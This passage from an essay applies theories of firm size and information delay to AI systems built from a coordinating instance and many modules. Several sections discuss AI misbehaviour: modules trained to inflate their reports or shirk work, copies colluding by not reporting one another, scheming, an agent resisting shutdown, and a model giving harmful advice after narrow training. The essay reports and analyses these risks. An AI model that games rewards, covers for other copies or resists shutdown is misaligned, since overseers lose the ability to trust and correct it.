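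Grossman and Hart give the example of a publisher that pays a printer for a certain number of copies of a book. The book sells well and the publisher wants more, but the contract does not mention a second printing. If the printer owns the press, it can hold out for a good price for the extra run. If the publisher owns the press, the printer has much less to bargain with. In either case the two sides reach a deal and the extra copies get printed, because Grossman and Hart assume that bargaining is free once everyone can see what needs doing. But ownership changes how much effort each side makes beforehand. A printer who expects a poor deal will put less into getting the press ready, and a publisher who expects one will put less into promoting the book. Giving the press to one side strengthens that side's incentive and weakens the other's, so a merger can be worse than no merger.

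In this theory, the owner cannot promise to intervene only when it helps, because residual rights are by definition the powers that nobody specified in advance. Grossman and Hart therefore reach Williamson's conclusion from different assumptions. For instance, they don't accept that a merger makes a business easier to audit.

The argument works only if a contract cannot specify the early effort. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in a chapter of Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy*, proved that if the two sides could bargain without cost over each year's actions as the year arrived, they would make the efficient investments even with no long-term contract. The side that feared a bad deal later could ask for more money at the start. In the workshop example, the firm would pay the manager to choose *x* = 1. The loss of £125,000 arises because the firm cannot specify or check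 *x*, which stands for things like care and attention.

### Lobbying the centre

Milgrom and Roberts also objected that the property-rights theory depends too much on physical assets. A consultancy or software company owns little besides desks and computers, and its value comes from the way its people work together. The theory either doesn't apply to such firms or implies that they could grow without limit.

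Milgrom and Roberts thought the important feature of a firm was central authority. A head office with the power to make useful interventions can also make harmful ones, and some employees will gain from those. Staff therefore spend time trying to persuade the people in charge by polishing presentations, withholding awkward figures and cultivating allies. Milgrom and Roberts call the resulting losses influence costs, which include the wasted effort, the bad decisions that follow from it, and whatever the firm does to limit the lobbying. Two independent companies have less of this problem because neither has the authority to decide for the other, but they may waste just as much on bargaining. Influence costs therefore limit a firm's size only where they exceed the bargaining costs that a merger would save.

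Managers find it hard to ignore lobbying because the people who lobby often hold information that the head office needs and will want to act on. Staff know this and keep lobbying. A firm can instead adopt rigid rules, such as promotion strictly by seniority, which leave nothing to argue about. Powell (2013), in *An Influence-Cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries*, showed that rules which look inefficient can be the best available response. A firm can also sell the unit. Meyer, Milgrom and Roberts (1992), in *Organizational Prospects, Influence Costs, and Ownership Changes*, argued that the threat of layoffs gives people in a firm with several units an extra reason to lobby, which helps explain why firms tend to sell their weak divisions.

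### An owner who can still act

Crémer found that in all these answers the principal can still act after signing the contract, by adjusting the accounts, renegotiating the price, or listening to a lobbyist. The contract therefore has to give the principal, as well as the agent, good reasons to behave. In the older principal-agent theory, the principal does nothing after writing the contract, so the contract only has to control the agent's behaviour. An owner who orders two merged divisions to act as if they were separate has not recreated the situation before the merger, because two separate firms had no common owner who could change the order.

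Closer observation can weaken a manager's incentives even when the principal is not greedy and judges the manager fairly and accurately. Crémer had earlier modelled a manager whose ability is uncertain and who works hard partly because good results are evidence of ability. If the owner can observe that ability directly, a bad result does the manager less harm, so the manager works less hard. This is why keeping a supplier at arm's length can be worthwhile.

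Hanson argued that large firms could leave their divisions alone but won't. A chief executive who did so would have little to do and should perhaps earn less than the people running the divisions, and few chief executives would accept that. In replies to readers on Overcoming Bias, he cited the Japanese keiretsu, groups of linked companies that seem to run themselves fairly independently, as a sign that the arrangement is feasible. The economist Arnold Kling, replying to Hanson on Econlib in December 2009, suggested that chief executives overrate their own judgement. He also gave an example of costly restraint, in which the insurer AIG left its Financial Products unit too free to write risky contracts. The unit could write them only because it traded on the whole company's credit rating, and it would never have got started as a separate business.

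Hanson's answer and Williamson's are compatible, since a chief executive's wish to interfere is one reason managers would doubt a promise of restraint. Foss (2006), in *Is Selective Intervention Really “Impossible”?*, objected that most of Williamson's reasons show that owning a business is costly, not that intervening in it is. Foss also doubted that promises within a firm are always less reliable than promises between firms. Williamson's comparison assumes that courts will enforce a contract between two companies, whereas they will not ordinarily settle a dispute between two divisions of one company. In a country with poor courts, promises within a firm might be more reliable.

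### Modules with nothing to protect

In a very large AI system, the coordinating instance can also intervene in its modules' work. It can discard a module's output, reassign its sub-task or cut its computing budget. It is much less clear that a module has anything to lose when this happens.

A module owns no machines and has no savings or career. A developer who wants it to look after a shared code library need not let it keep any profit from the library, so there may be no high-powered incentives for a merger to spoil. In the workshop example, a manager who valued the firm's money as highly as their own would choose *x* = 1 whatever share the firm took. Even an imperfect match of aims would remove most of the loss. If the manager valued each pound the firm received at 80p and the takings were split in half, each pound of takings would be worth 90p to the manager, who would choose *x* = 0.9.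 The loss would fall from £125,000 to £5,000.

That arithmetic is certain, but applying it to modules is an inference, which assumes that training has left each module with an aim close to the whole system's. The arithmetic also covers only the costs that arise from differences in goals. Leaving modules alone does not help with a task that requires someone to combine what they each know.

A broken promise also affects modules differently from managers. A manager who loses a bonus this year works less hard next year. A model's weights usually stay fixed while it works, so an override today changes a module's behaviour tomorrow only if the module's context includes a record of it or the developer trains on the result. How the module was treated in training therefore probably matters most.

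Where effort is hard to specify, a developer may also see more than an employer does. A record of every step shows how many tests a module ran and how much computation it used. The developer could specify both in the module's instructions, as in Milgrom and Roberts's case of free bargaining, but could not tell from the record whether the module chose the right tests.

### Binding the centre with code

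If modules did have something to lose, a developer would have a remedy that a chief executive lacks. The software around the coordinating instance could let it stop a module only when an automated test fails or the module exceeds its budget, and block every other command, so no court would have to enforce the rule.

Random checks are a good use for such a rule. Crémer cites Fahad Khalil's study of a principal who has the right to audit but cannot promise to use it. If the threat of an audit has already made everyone honest, auditing wastes money, so the principal is tempted to skip it, and then the threat stops working. A program that inspects one result in twenty, chosen at random, will keep doing so whether or not anyone has cheated lately.

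Programs can also be written to commit to cooperating with each other. The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both cooperate. Between strangers who play once, the promise "I will cooperate if you do" is worthless. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a solution that Moshe Tennenholtz proposed in 2004, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's source code. If both submit the program "cooperate if the opponent is an exact copy of this program, and otherwise defect", they cooperate. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program, because the opponent's program would then defect.

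By the same logic, a module's program could invest fully only if the centre's program contains a rule of restraint, and invest half as much otherwise. The centre would then have a reason to adopt the rule, and the module could see that it had. The mathematics of such games is well established, but some methods are limited. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that programs which simulate each other, instead of comparing text, cannot reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's general result unless they share a source of random numbers.

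Tennenholtz's programs are short, and their text determines what they do. A model cannot predict how another trained model will behave by reading its billions of weights. Two copies of a model can confirm that their weights are identical, but they may still behave differently because their inputs differ. A rule in ordinary software around the models is easier to verify than anything inside them.

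### What a rule gives up

Grossman and Hart's point about residual rights applies to code as much as to contracts. A rule written in advance allows only the interventions its writer foresaw, so it will exclude some good ones. Milgrom and Roberts likewise concluded that a firm that restricts the authority to intervene gives up some interventions that would have helped.

The workshop example shows when a binding rule is worth having. Suppose that a centre that can intervene as it likes would gain £200,000 from coordination. With the manager's weaker effort, the total surplus is £375,000 plus £200,000, or £575,000. A binding rule restores full effort but permits only the foreseen interventions. If those bring in 40% of the gain, the total is £500,000 plus £80,000, or £580,000, slightly more than without the rule. If they bring in 30%, the total is £560,000, which is less. The rule is worth having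 if the interventions it rules out would have gained less than £125,000, the surplus lost to weaker effort. A system that does the same kind of work every day might meet that condition, while one that keeps taking on new kinds of task probably would not.

The rule also holds only if the party it binds cannot change it. Williamson used the example of Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. This worked because the crew would not untie him. A coordinating instance that can edit its own rules is not bound by them. Even if it cannot edit them, its developer can, and so becomes the principal who could break the promise. Developers have good reasons to keep that power, since a system that nobody can correct is dangerous if the rule turns out to be wrong.

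How much this matters depends on whether modules have stakes, and training could create them. Suppose a developer trains each module on the credit it receives from the coordinating instance. If half the credit for careful groundwork regularly goes to modules that build on it later, training will favour modules that do less groundwork, just as the workshop manager chose 0.5. Training will also favour modules whose reports make their work look important, which would be an influence cost. This cost can arise without machines, property or ambition, so Milgrom and Roberts's theory probably applies to modules better than Grossman and Hart's does. This argument is conjecture, though each step follows from how rewards shape a model. The developer could adopt one of Powell's rigid rules and award credit by a fixed formula that reports cannot influence. Modules would then have no reason to lobby, but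 they would work towards whatever the formula measures, like the builder who earns a bonus for speed.

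## Theory: the time it takes to gather information

Even if every module had the same aim as the coordinating instance, the system would still need time to combine what its modules know, and some of that knowledge would be out of date before the system used it. Economists have modelled this problem in firms whose managers are all loyal and honest, though Garicano and Prat describe such work as less developed than the study of incentives.

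### Managers as processors

*The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (Radner, 1993) models managers as processors of limited capacity. Each manager has an inbox and a running total, and can add one item from the inbox to the total in each step. Sending the total to a colleague takes no time, but the colleague needs a step to read it (Cukrowski, 1995, *The Hierarchical Organization of Management in the Firm*). The items might be yesterday's sales at a chain's shops, which the firm adds up to decide how much to produce. The model also covers choosing the best of many projects, because a manager can keep the better of two and discard the other. In both tasks, how the managers group the items does not affect the answer, so they can divide the work.

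Suppose 1,024 shops send in figures. One manager needs 1,024 steps to add them up. If 32 managers take 32 figures each, they have 32 subtotals after 32 steps. Then 16 of the managers each add a colleague's subtotal to their own, which leaves 16 subtotals. Four more rounds of halving leave a single total after 37 steps. In general, *P* managers need *N*/*P* + log₂*P* steps to combine *N* items, where log₂*P* is the number of times *P* must be halved to reach 1. *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I* (Schulte and Grüner, 2003) builds up this result for cases where *P* is a power of two and divides *N* evenly.

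| Managers | Steps until the total is ready | Figures and subtotals read by all managers together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 32 | 37 | 1,055 |
| 128 | 15 | 1,151 |
| 512 | 11 | 1,535 |
| 1,024 | 11 | 2,047 |

Hiring more than 512 managers would not shorten the delay. Each step combines at most two results into one, so the number of figures behind any result can at most double. Reaching 1,024 figures takes ten doublings, plus one step for the managers to read their first figures, for a total of 11 steps. The delay therefore grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of figures, however many managers there are. This growth is slow, since a million shops would need about 21 steps and a billion about 31.

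Speed depends on how managers are arranged as well as on how many there are. In the fastest arrangement, the top manager reads raw figures alongside everyone else and then takes subtotals from colleagues of every rank. An ordinary organisation chart, with one boss above 32 subordinates, uses 33 managers and takes 64 steps, because the boss waits 32 steps and then reads 32 subtotals. Cukrowski quotes Radner's remark that AT&T called reporting across ranks "skip-level reporting", but that few companies seemed to do it. An AI developer could adopt it easily, since concerns about status would not get in the way.

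Sharing the work can also make the answer more accurate. Schulte and Grüner supposed that a manager comparing two projects sometimes discards the better one by mistake. If that happens 5% of the time, one manager working through 1,024 projects picks the best one only about 2% of the time, because a good project read early must come through hundreds of comparisons. With 512 managers in the fastest arrangement, the best project goes through only ten comparisons and is chosen about 60% of the time. Cukrowski found that the ordinary chart makes smaller errors than the fastest arrangement when managers have different ideas of what the best project is. Copies of one model would probably agree on which project is best, which favours the fastest arrangement. But they might also make the same mistakes, and the 60% figure assumes that they don't.

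Michael Keren and David Levhari had studied delay in 1979 and 1983, in hierarchies where everyone reports to the rank directly above. Van Zandt's *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem* (1994) treats their work as a version of Radner's model limited to such hierarchies. In both models, a larger firm takes longer to decide, so if delay is costly, the cost per unit may eventually rise with size. But Keren, Levhari and Radner assumed a cost of delay without working out where it came from.

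### What old news is worth

Delay makes sales figures less useful because sales change while managers are adding them up. Suppose each shop's sales have a correlation of 0.95 from one step to the next. The best forecast from a figure that is *d* steps old then accounts for a share 0.95²ᵈ of the variation in current sales. That share is about 32% after 11 steps, and about 2% after the 37 steps that 32 managers take. For a firm with a million shops and as many managers as it could use, the share would be about 12%.

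A firm can act before it has a complete total, however. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (Van Zandt and Radner, 1996) studies a firm that sets its output every period to meet the total demand of many sales offices. The firm's forecast can combine older figures with very recent ones. This allows a large firm to do better than the 12% suggests, but it also gives delegation a drawback that was absent when Radner considered a single batch of figures. A manager who spends a step reading a subordinate's summary could have used that step to read a fresh figure. Van Zandt and Radner compare this to a manager who would rather read today's newspaper than a summary of the previous five days' news.

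Suppose every figure loses half its forecasting value with each step, and a manager can read either a fresh figure worth 1 or a subordinate's summary. The subordinate has read one figure per step about other, unrelated offices. The newest is now worth ½, the one before it ¼, the one before that ⅛, and so on. These values add up to less than 1 however long the subordinate has been reading, so the manager should read the fresh figure instead. Van Zandt and Radner give a case like this in which a single manager makes the best forecast even though additional managers would cost nothing. If figures keep 90% of their value with each step, a summary of five is worth about 3.7 fresh figures, so delegating improves the forecast.

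In a later version of the paper, Van Zandt and Radner (1999) called the general limit the "iron law of delay". A decision can use only a limited number of figures of any given age, so recent news about one market crowds out recent news about the others. The limit is higher for a processor that can take in more at once. A module that can combine a hundred reports in one operation could cover a million in three rounds, though each report would have to be short enough for a hundred to fit in its context window.

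Size also has benefits in this model. Surprises in separate markets partly cancel out. If demand at each of 100 unrelated shops is typically off by 10 units, total demand is typically off by about 100, not 1,000. And if one market's sales help predict another's, a large firm can spread the cost of studying them, an advantage that the economist Kenneth Arrow had emphasised.

Whether size helps depends on how closely related the markets are. If they all follow one trend, apart from noise, a firm with a thousand markets can use a small firm's forecasting method, scale up the answer, and have lower costs per market. If the markets are unrelated and the cost of an error grows with its square, costs per market eventually rise as the firm grows. Van Zandt and Radner tested whether delay was responsible by repeating the calculation for managers who could think instantly but might have to pay for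 data. With unrelated markets, size then made no difference to the cost per market.

Delay doesn't explain every result, though. With squared errors and surprises that hit all markets at once, costs per market rose even when thinking took no time, so the results depend partly on the assumed cost of errors. Radner and Van Zandt (1992) had already found in *Information Processing in Firms and Returns to Scale* that returns could run "from increasing to sharply decreasing" depending on assumptions of this kind. These models show that delay can limit a firm whose members all agree, but not that it must.

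### Why a large firm cannot copy several small ones

In 1934 Nicholas Kaldor argued that a firm cannot copy coordination. He was replying to economists who held that costs per unit should never rise with size, because a large firm can always run copies of several small ones side by side. Kaldor reasoned that a coordinating manager has to compare each decision with all the others, so every decision must "pass through a single brain". Van Zandt and Radner showed that the difficulty remains even when many brains share the work.

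In one of their examples, 1,024 separate firms each choose the better of two projects. Each firm has an administrator who can compare two projects in one step, so all the choices are ready after one step. If the firms merge and choose the best 1,024 of all 2,048 projects, they get a better list, but choosing it takes more than ten steps with any number of administrators, because some comparisons must wait for the results of others.

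Van Zandt and Radner define a firm by the decisions its members make together. Two farmers who buy a large tractor and cultivate their fields as one have formed a new enterprise, even if each still owns the same land. If the merged firm let each unit go on choosing for itself, it would do exactly as well as the small firms did, but by this definition it would again be 1,024 firms.

Williamson's answer to the puzzle of selective intervention is that the owner cannot be trusted to leave a division alone. In this theory, even a perfectly trustworthy owner needs time to gather the information for a useful intervention. Delay therefore limits how many decisions a centre should make itself, but not how many units it can own.

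### Leaving decisions to lower levels

A firm can reduce the problem by letting lower offices decide some things on fresher information. In Van Zandt's 1994 overview, a firm divides a resource among shops whose needs keep changing. A single office serving *n* shops has information 4 + log₂*n* steps old, where the 4 is for arithmetic that takes the same time for any number of shops. For 1,024 shops, that is 14 steps. If the firm sets up 32 division offices with 32 shops each, each division's information is 9 steps old. The centre then divides the resource among the divisions using their totals, but its information is 18 steps old.

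With a correlation of 0.95 per step, the single office can use about 24% of the variation in the shops' needs, while the divisions can use 40% and the centre 16%. Nearly all the useful adjustment happens between shops in the same division, so the firm gains overall.

Van Zandt (2002), in *Structure and Returns to Scale of Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, asked how far a firm can extend such a hierarchy by adding levels. An office that divides resources among 32 units can save at most 31 units of cost, and old information reduces the saving. The following results keep the numbers above and add levels of the same shape.

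| Level of office | Shops below each office | Age of its information, in steps | Saving, out of a possible 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 9 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 18 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 32,768 | 27 | 1.9 |
| 4 | about 1 million | 36 | 0.8 |

Every office in the table does the same amount of calculation. If calculation is free, each new level saves a little, and the firm can grow without limit. If running an office costs 3 units, the first two levels are worth having but the third is not, so the largest worthwhile firm has 1,024 shops. Van Zandt proved more generally that delay alone does not limit the size of such a hierarchy, but delay combined with any positive wage for managers does. He also found that when the environment changes faster, the best hierarchies are smaller and leave more decisions to their lower offices.

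In *Hierarchy Size and Environmental Uncertainty*, Meagher, Orbay and Van Zandt (2001) asked how many staff a firm should assign to a fixed task. Their firm tracks one changing quantity through noisy readings. Taking more readings averages out the noise, but the staff need longer to combine them. If the noise in each reading has a variance of 1 and the quantity's drift has a variance of 0.01 per step, the firm does best with 64 readings at a time. The best number falls to eight when the drift variance is 0.1. When it is 1, the firm should take a single reading and use it at once.

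If managers cost nothing, the best staff size is larger when the environment changes more slowly. Meagher and colleagues found that when managers are paid, the best staff size is largest at a moderate rate of change. If the environment barely changes, one manager who updates the estimate occasionally can keep up, and if it changes very quickly, the staff's conclusions are out of date before they are ready.

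Other models of firms with a shared goal deal with specialised knowledge. In Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont's *The Firm as a Communication Network* (1994), people process a kind of information faster the more often they handle it. Specialists save time on their own work but have more to tell one another. In Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), workers learn to solve common problems and pass rare ones up to experts, so not everyone has to learn everything.

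Copies of one model all start with the same knowledge, which removes most of the reason for Garicano's hierarchy. A hierarchy is useful again if a large model costs more to run than a small one, because a developer can save money by sending every problem to the small model first and passing on only those it cannot solve.

### Faster processors and a faster world

The important quantity in all these models is how much the world changes while the firm is deciding. Meagher and colleagues point out that speeding up the managers has the same effect as slowing down the environment. In the example of the shops, if managers work twice as fast while the shops' needs change at the same rate as before, information at every level is half as old. Five levels are then worth having if the cost per office stays the same, and the largest worthwhile firm grows from 1,024 shops to about 33 million. If the shops'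 needs also begin to change twice as fast, the largest worthwhile firm shrinks back to 1,024 shops.

Modules that run much faster than people could therefore support a far larger centre than any company has, as long as the things they deal with don't speed up too. For example, if a system managing warehouse stock for human shoppers took a minute per step, it could combine a million figures in about 21 minutes, and few shoppers change their habits that quickly. The advantage disappears if the system's rivals run just as fast. Van Zandt and Radner made a similar point about companies. They cited research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues linking information technology to smaller firms, although faster processing alone should produce larger ones. One explanation they offered was that the technology had also made each firm's competitors quicker.

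Much of what a coordinating instance has to track is the work of its own modules. If a thousand modules are editing one large program, that program is the changing environment. Running every module ten times faster also makes the program change ten times faster, so a summary that takes 11 steps to assemble is as out of date as before. Faster hardware finishes the job sooner but does not let the coordinating instance oversee more modules. To let it oversee more, the developer has to make the modules' parts of the work depend less on one another.

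Stale information does little harm in some tasks. A theorem does not change while modules are proving it, so a completed step of the proof remains useful however long it takes to reach the other modules. Delay then causes waiting and some duplicated work. The real-time models apply fully to systems that have to keep responding, such as those that control equipment or defend a computer network.

Faster processors also make the signal delay between distant sites matter more. Light needs about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth, so if a step took one millisecond, a report from the far side of the planet would be at least 67 steps old on arrival. At a correlation of 0.95 per step, it would keep about a thousandth of its forecasting value. A developer can avoid the problem by putting the modules that must act together in one building, where a signal crosses 200 metres of fibre in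 a microsecond. Modules on different continents would have to make most decisions locally, as Van Zandt's division offices do.

### What the models leave out

Adding up numbers is an unusually easy form of coordination because a subtotal contains everything the next manager needs, whereas a module's summary of a week's programming always omits something. Van Zandt and Radner treat their numbers as stand-ins for reports that take time to read and check, so their models account for the time but not the lost detail. A hierarchy of modules would have both problems, and the loss of detail is part of Williamson's control loss. The models also assume that managers honestly pass on what they know, so they leave out any losses from differing goals.

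The firms in these models are also simpler than real ones. Van Zandt and Radner let their firm make only one central decision, while real firms leave many decisions to their divisions. They recognised that this could make the limit on size look lower than it is. But their separate firms do not coordinate with each other at all. Real firms respond to prices and sign contracts, so separation is less of a disadvantage than the models suggest, and the models could put the limit too high. Van Zandt's 2002 model allows decisions at several levels but still leaves out markets, and he expected that including them would make the largest worthwhile firm smaller.

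Markets take time too. Sellers have to notice that stock is running down, change their prices, and wait for buyers to respond. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1940, against proposals for central planning, that the practical question was which method adjusts more quickly to daily change. The models described here calculate the delay for the central office but not for the market. Van Zandt and Radner thought a proper theory would put markets and managers under the same processing limits, but they left that to later research.

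## Arguments and models about firms made of AI copies

A firm can lose by growing even if all its managers are loyal, because its information arrives late. Several writers on AI think that such losses are small compared with those from disloyalty, which a firm staffed by copies of one model would avoid. Wei Dai (2019) made an early version of this argument in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any work a person can. Dai reasoned that larger companies already have an advantage in many industries, and that companies stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. If every worker were an AGI aligned with the chief executive's intentions, Dai argued, the company would save almost everything it now loses to monitoring, office politics and deals that fail because each side hides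 what it knows.

One benefit of size on Dai's list is that merged monopolies can supply each other at cost. Suppose one monopoly makes a battery for £20 and another resells it at no further cost. Nobody will pay £100, and every £1 off that price brings one more buyer. The maker does best by charging the reseller £60. The reseller then charges £80 and sells 20, and together they earn £1,200. A merged firm would charge £60, sell 40 and earn £1,600, so customers would also gain from the lower price. Two separate companies could agree to split the extra £400, but each has a reason to misstate its costs while they haggle. Copies with the same aim could report their costs truthfully. Dai saw no efficiency reason why copies of one AGI should not control everything, and expected that some countries might put their whole economy under one AGI to get ahead of the rest.

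In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines a Google in which copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace all 30,000 middle managers. The copies plan every product, review every code change and handle every negotiation. A central copy gathers what the others have learned and sends out new, specialised copies. Patel expects almost no miscommunication among them, and expects every employee to work only for Google's profit. He gives a 25% chance that this roughly describes how such firms will work.

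Hadfield and Koh, who called the obstacles to growth intrinsic to humans, also predict that firms might grow suddenly. In a 2023 model by Chen, Elliott and Koh, firms can merge to combine their skills. As the cost of keeping different skills in one firm falls, the economy jumps from many specialised firms to a few that operate across many industries.

All these arguments depend on the parts of the firm sharing the owner's aim. Copying a model can help give the parts a common aim, but it cannot make that aim the owner's.

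### Copies that agree with each other

Dai assumes that the workers' aims match the owner's by describing the workers as aligned. Patel expects the agency problem between shareholders and his chief-executive copies to get worse, because the copies would know everything about the company while the shareholders would know roughly what they know now. Copying would then move the conflict of interest from the middle of the firm to the top. It might also make the conflict harder to notice. In a company of people, a manager who diverts money risks a colleague reporting it, but ten thousand copies with the same slightly wrong aim would have no reason to report one another.

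Hadfield and Koh doubt that anyone can be sure what an AI agent is optimising. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write code with security holes, and the model then also advised a user who had trouble with a spouse to hire an assassin. This matters for Patel's firm, which would train specialised versions of its central model for different jobs. If extra training for one skill can change how a model behaves elsewhere, the specialised versions may no longer share the central model's aims.

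Even exact copies can have conflicting goals. Identical twins may quarrel over the last slice of cake because they have the same tastes. Suppose a developer tells one copy to finish a program's login page and another to finish its payment page, both by noon. If there is only one machine for testing, each copy has a reason to keep the other off it. The developer could tell both to care about the whole program, but each would still have to judge from its own limited information which test mattered more.

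*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that when one language model delegates to another, hidden information and diverging goals both arise. Its main case is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal of its own. Almost any delegation creates hidden information, but whether a model has covert goals depends on its training, so theory cannot establish that it does. Laboratory evidence does suggest, though, that models that behave well alone do not always behave well in teams.

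Copies also share their mistakes. Hadfield and Koh point out that when the same AI agent works in many places, its errors do not average out as different people's errors tend to. Suppose a reviewer overlooks 10% of the faults in a program. If three reviewers make their mistakes independently, one fault in a thousand gets past all of them. If they are copies that overlook exactly the same faults, one in ten does, and the extra reviews catch nothing more. If half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared blind spot, about one fault in twenty gets through, however many copies review the program.

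Hadfield and Koh's example is the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when share prices lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and automated trading probably made the fall worse. The example fits only loosely, because the study they cite points to automated traders' limited capacity to absorb a wave of selling, not to errors the programs shared. The reviewers' arithmetic is a better reason to take the problem seriously.

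A developer can reduce shared errors by checking one model's work with a different model. But the different model may also have different aims, and Dai's argument relies on all the copies having the same aims. A firm of copies therefore has to trade off agreement among its parts against their ability to catch each other's mistakes. Giving the copies different instructions preserves more agreement, but it removes only the errors that depend on instructions.

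### When bonuses and dismissal stop working

If alignment fails, an employer's usual remedies may fail too. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) examines three: incentives, monitoring and enforcement. A bonus does not motivate an AI agent that does not value money. A designer could make it value money, but would then have created the conflict of interest that bonuses are meant to fix. Kolt also argues that many failures come from incompetence. For example, a customer-service AI agent that misstates a company's refund policy in an unfamiliar case has no motive that a better contract could change.

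Monitoring is hard because AI agents may act faster than people can follow and in ways that people cannot interpret. Other AI agents can monitor them, but Kolt notes that these are open to the same failures. Enforcement relies on threats, and by default fines or a damaged reputation do little to deter an AI agent. The principal can still end the relationship by shutting the agent down, but this may be expensive if a business depends on it, and a capable agent might resist.

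Kolt and Dai both describe AI systems as lacking self-interest, which makes bonuses useless in Kolt's account and unnecessary in Dai's. Which description fits depends on why the system fails. Kolt writes mostly about people who use AI agents, and the developer of a very large system has a stronger tool than they do because it can retrain the model. But dismissal works less well for the developer than for an ordinary employer. A company that dismisses a careless accountant hires someone with different habits, while a developer that replaces a careless copy with another gets the same habits back, unless the carelessness came from the copy's inputs.

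Kolt also asks whether a sub-agent should answer to the AI agent that created it or to the person at the top. Under the common law, an agent may normally appoint a sub-agent only if it reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when it cannot reach the principal. A coordinating instance that starts thousands of copies a day would need standing permission. The person who gave that permission would then know less about the copies' work than the coordinating instance did.

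Economists disagree about how much agency theory can say about failures of this kind. The AI researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI systems might learn to seek influence by gaming whatever standard people applied to them. Robin Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, replied that this fear does not fit the large economic literature on agency failures. That literature usually finds modest losses, but partly because most models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent and can enforce the contract. Models in which the agent is more capable than the principal are very rare, and small changes to any of these models can change the result. The models also measure what an agent keeps from its job, but not what it might later do with the money or influence. The literature therefore neither confirms nor refutes Christiano's fear.

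The theory should fit better inside a system of copies. A coordinating instance and a module that run the same model are equally capable, so neither is likely to have options that the other could not think of. The relationship between the whole system and its human owner is the unusual case, because there the agent understands more than the principal.

### The costs that shared aims leave behind

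A reader who replied to Dai's post doubted that successful alignment would remove most of the disadvantages of size. The reader had worked in large companies and had not been at odds with their aims, but had found their plans too large and complicated for an employee to understand. The reader thought that conveying such a plan to everyone might take a lot of resources even among AGIs that all wanted it to succeed. The lossless reports Patel describes would not fully solve this problem, because it is easy to send a copy a complete record, but the copy still has to process it. Patel suggests in a footnote that a narrow channel may be useful because it forces the sender to work out what matters.

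Dai replied using Hanson's idea of leaving divisions alone except on rare occasions. Managers who shared the owner's aims would have no reason to distrust a promise to do this, so the merged firm would do at least as well as its parts had separately.

The reader raised another loss, however. Separate companies survive or fail on their own results, which shows which are good at their work, but divisions of one company survive together. Dai answered that the owner could keep separate accounts and close a division that lost money. That works while there is something to compare the division with. If one division makes all the world's computer chips and charges the others £50 a chip, nobody can tell whether a better-run chip maker would charge £30. Patel similarly concedes that planning inside a firm needs an outside measure of success, which profit and loss provide in a market, and for this reason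 he doubts that one firm must end up owning everything.

If the owner ran two chip divisions against each other with copies of one model managing both, the copies would probably make many of the same choices, so the owner would learn less than from a contest between two companies. Shared aims are therefore enough to support Dai's claim that firms could grow much larger, but the claim that one AGI should control everything also requires the AGI to judge its own performance without rivals. Dai still had some doubt, because Hanson had remarked that people whose values match perfectly can still coordinate badly.

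### A model in which knowledge can move

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, also predict larger firms, but their model does not require loyal workers. They start from Hayek's 1945 argument that central planning fails because much useful knowledge is local and nobody can pass it on in time, or at all. They build this into Grossman and Hart's property-rights theory, in which ownership affects how hard people work by changing their bargaining power.

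Suppose two café managers and a headquarters each decide how much effort to put in, and no contract can specify that effort. Afterwards they divide the takings by a standard rule, the Shapley value, which pays each of them the average of what they add on arrival, taken over every possible order in which the three could arrive. The managers can work with headquarters but not directly with each other. A given manager arrives last in a third of the orders, second after headquarters in a sixth, and before headquarters in the remaining half, with nobody to work with.

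Suppose an extra hour of a manager's effort is worth £1 when the manager and headquarters have only that manager's café. The coordination gain, λ, is how many times more the hour is worth when headquarters controls both cafés. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of the £1 that the manager could earn without headquarters.

If headquarters owns the cafés, the manager's reward for the hour includes λ/6 pounds, from the orders in which headquarters comes first and the other manager has yet to arrive. If the managers own them, it includes 1/6 from those orders and α/2 from the orders in which the manager is alone. The reward from the orders in which the manager comes last is the same in both cases. Central ownership therefore encourages more effort when λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to

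λ > 1 + 3α

When λ is 1.5 and α is 0.1, the manager gets 25p under central ownership and about 22p under local ownership. If α rises to 0.4, the manager gets about 37p under local ownership, and λ would have to exceed 2.2 for central ownership to give the manager more. Headquarters always works harder when it owns the cafés, so central ownership can sometimes be better even when λ is below the threshold.

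Suppose that each café is worthless without knowledge that only its manager has. Even if headquarters owns both cafés, when it works with one manager it can use only that manager's café, so the coordination gain no longer affects the bargain. The manager's reward falls to about 17p under central ownership and stays at 22p under local ownership, while headquarters works equally hard either way. Local ownership is now better however large λ is, which is Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's version of Hayek's argument.

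AI can reverse this by turning the manager's knowledge into something headquarters can own, such as a model trained on sales records and recorded conversations. The café and the knowledge then change owners together, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again. An early example is Mrs. Fields Cookies, whose headquarters in the 1980s used software to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to promote and when to hand out free samples. The shift can also go the other way, since branches may be able to manage without headquarters if its knowledge becomes easy to copy.

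A last version has *N* cafés and a headquarters that can attend to only *K* of them. Central ownership is then better if

λ > (*N*/*K*) × [1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)]

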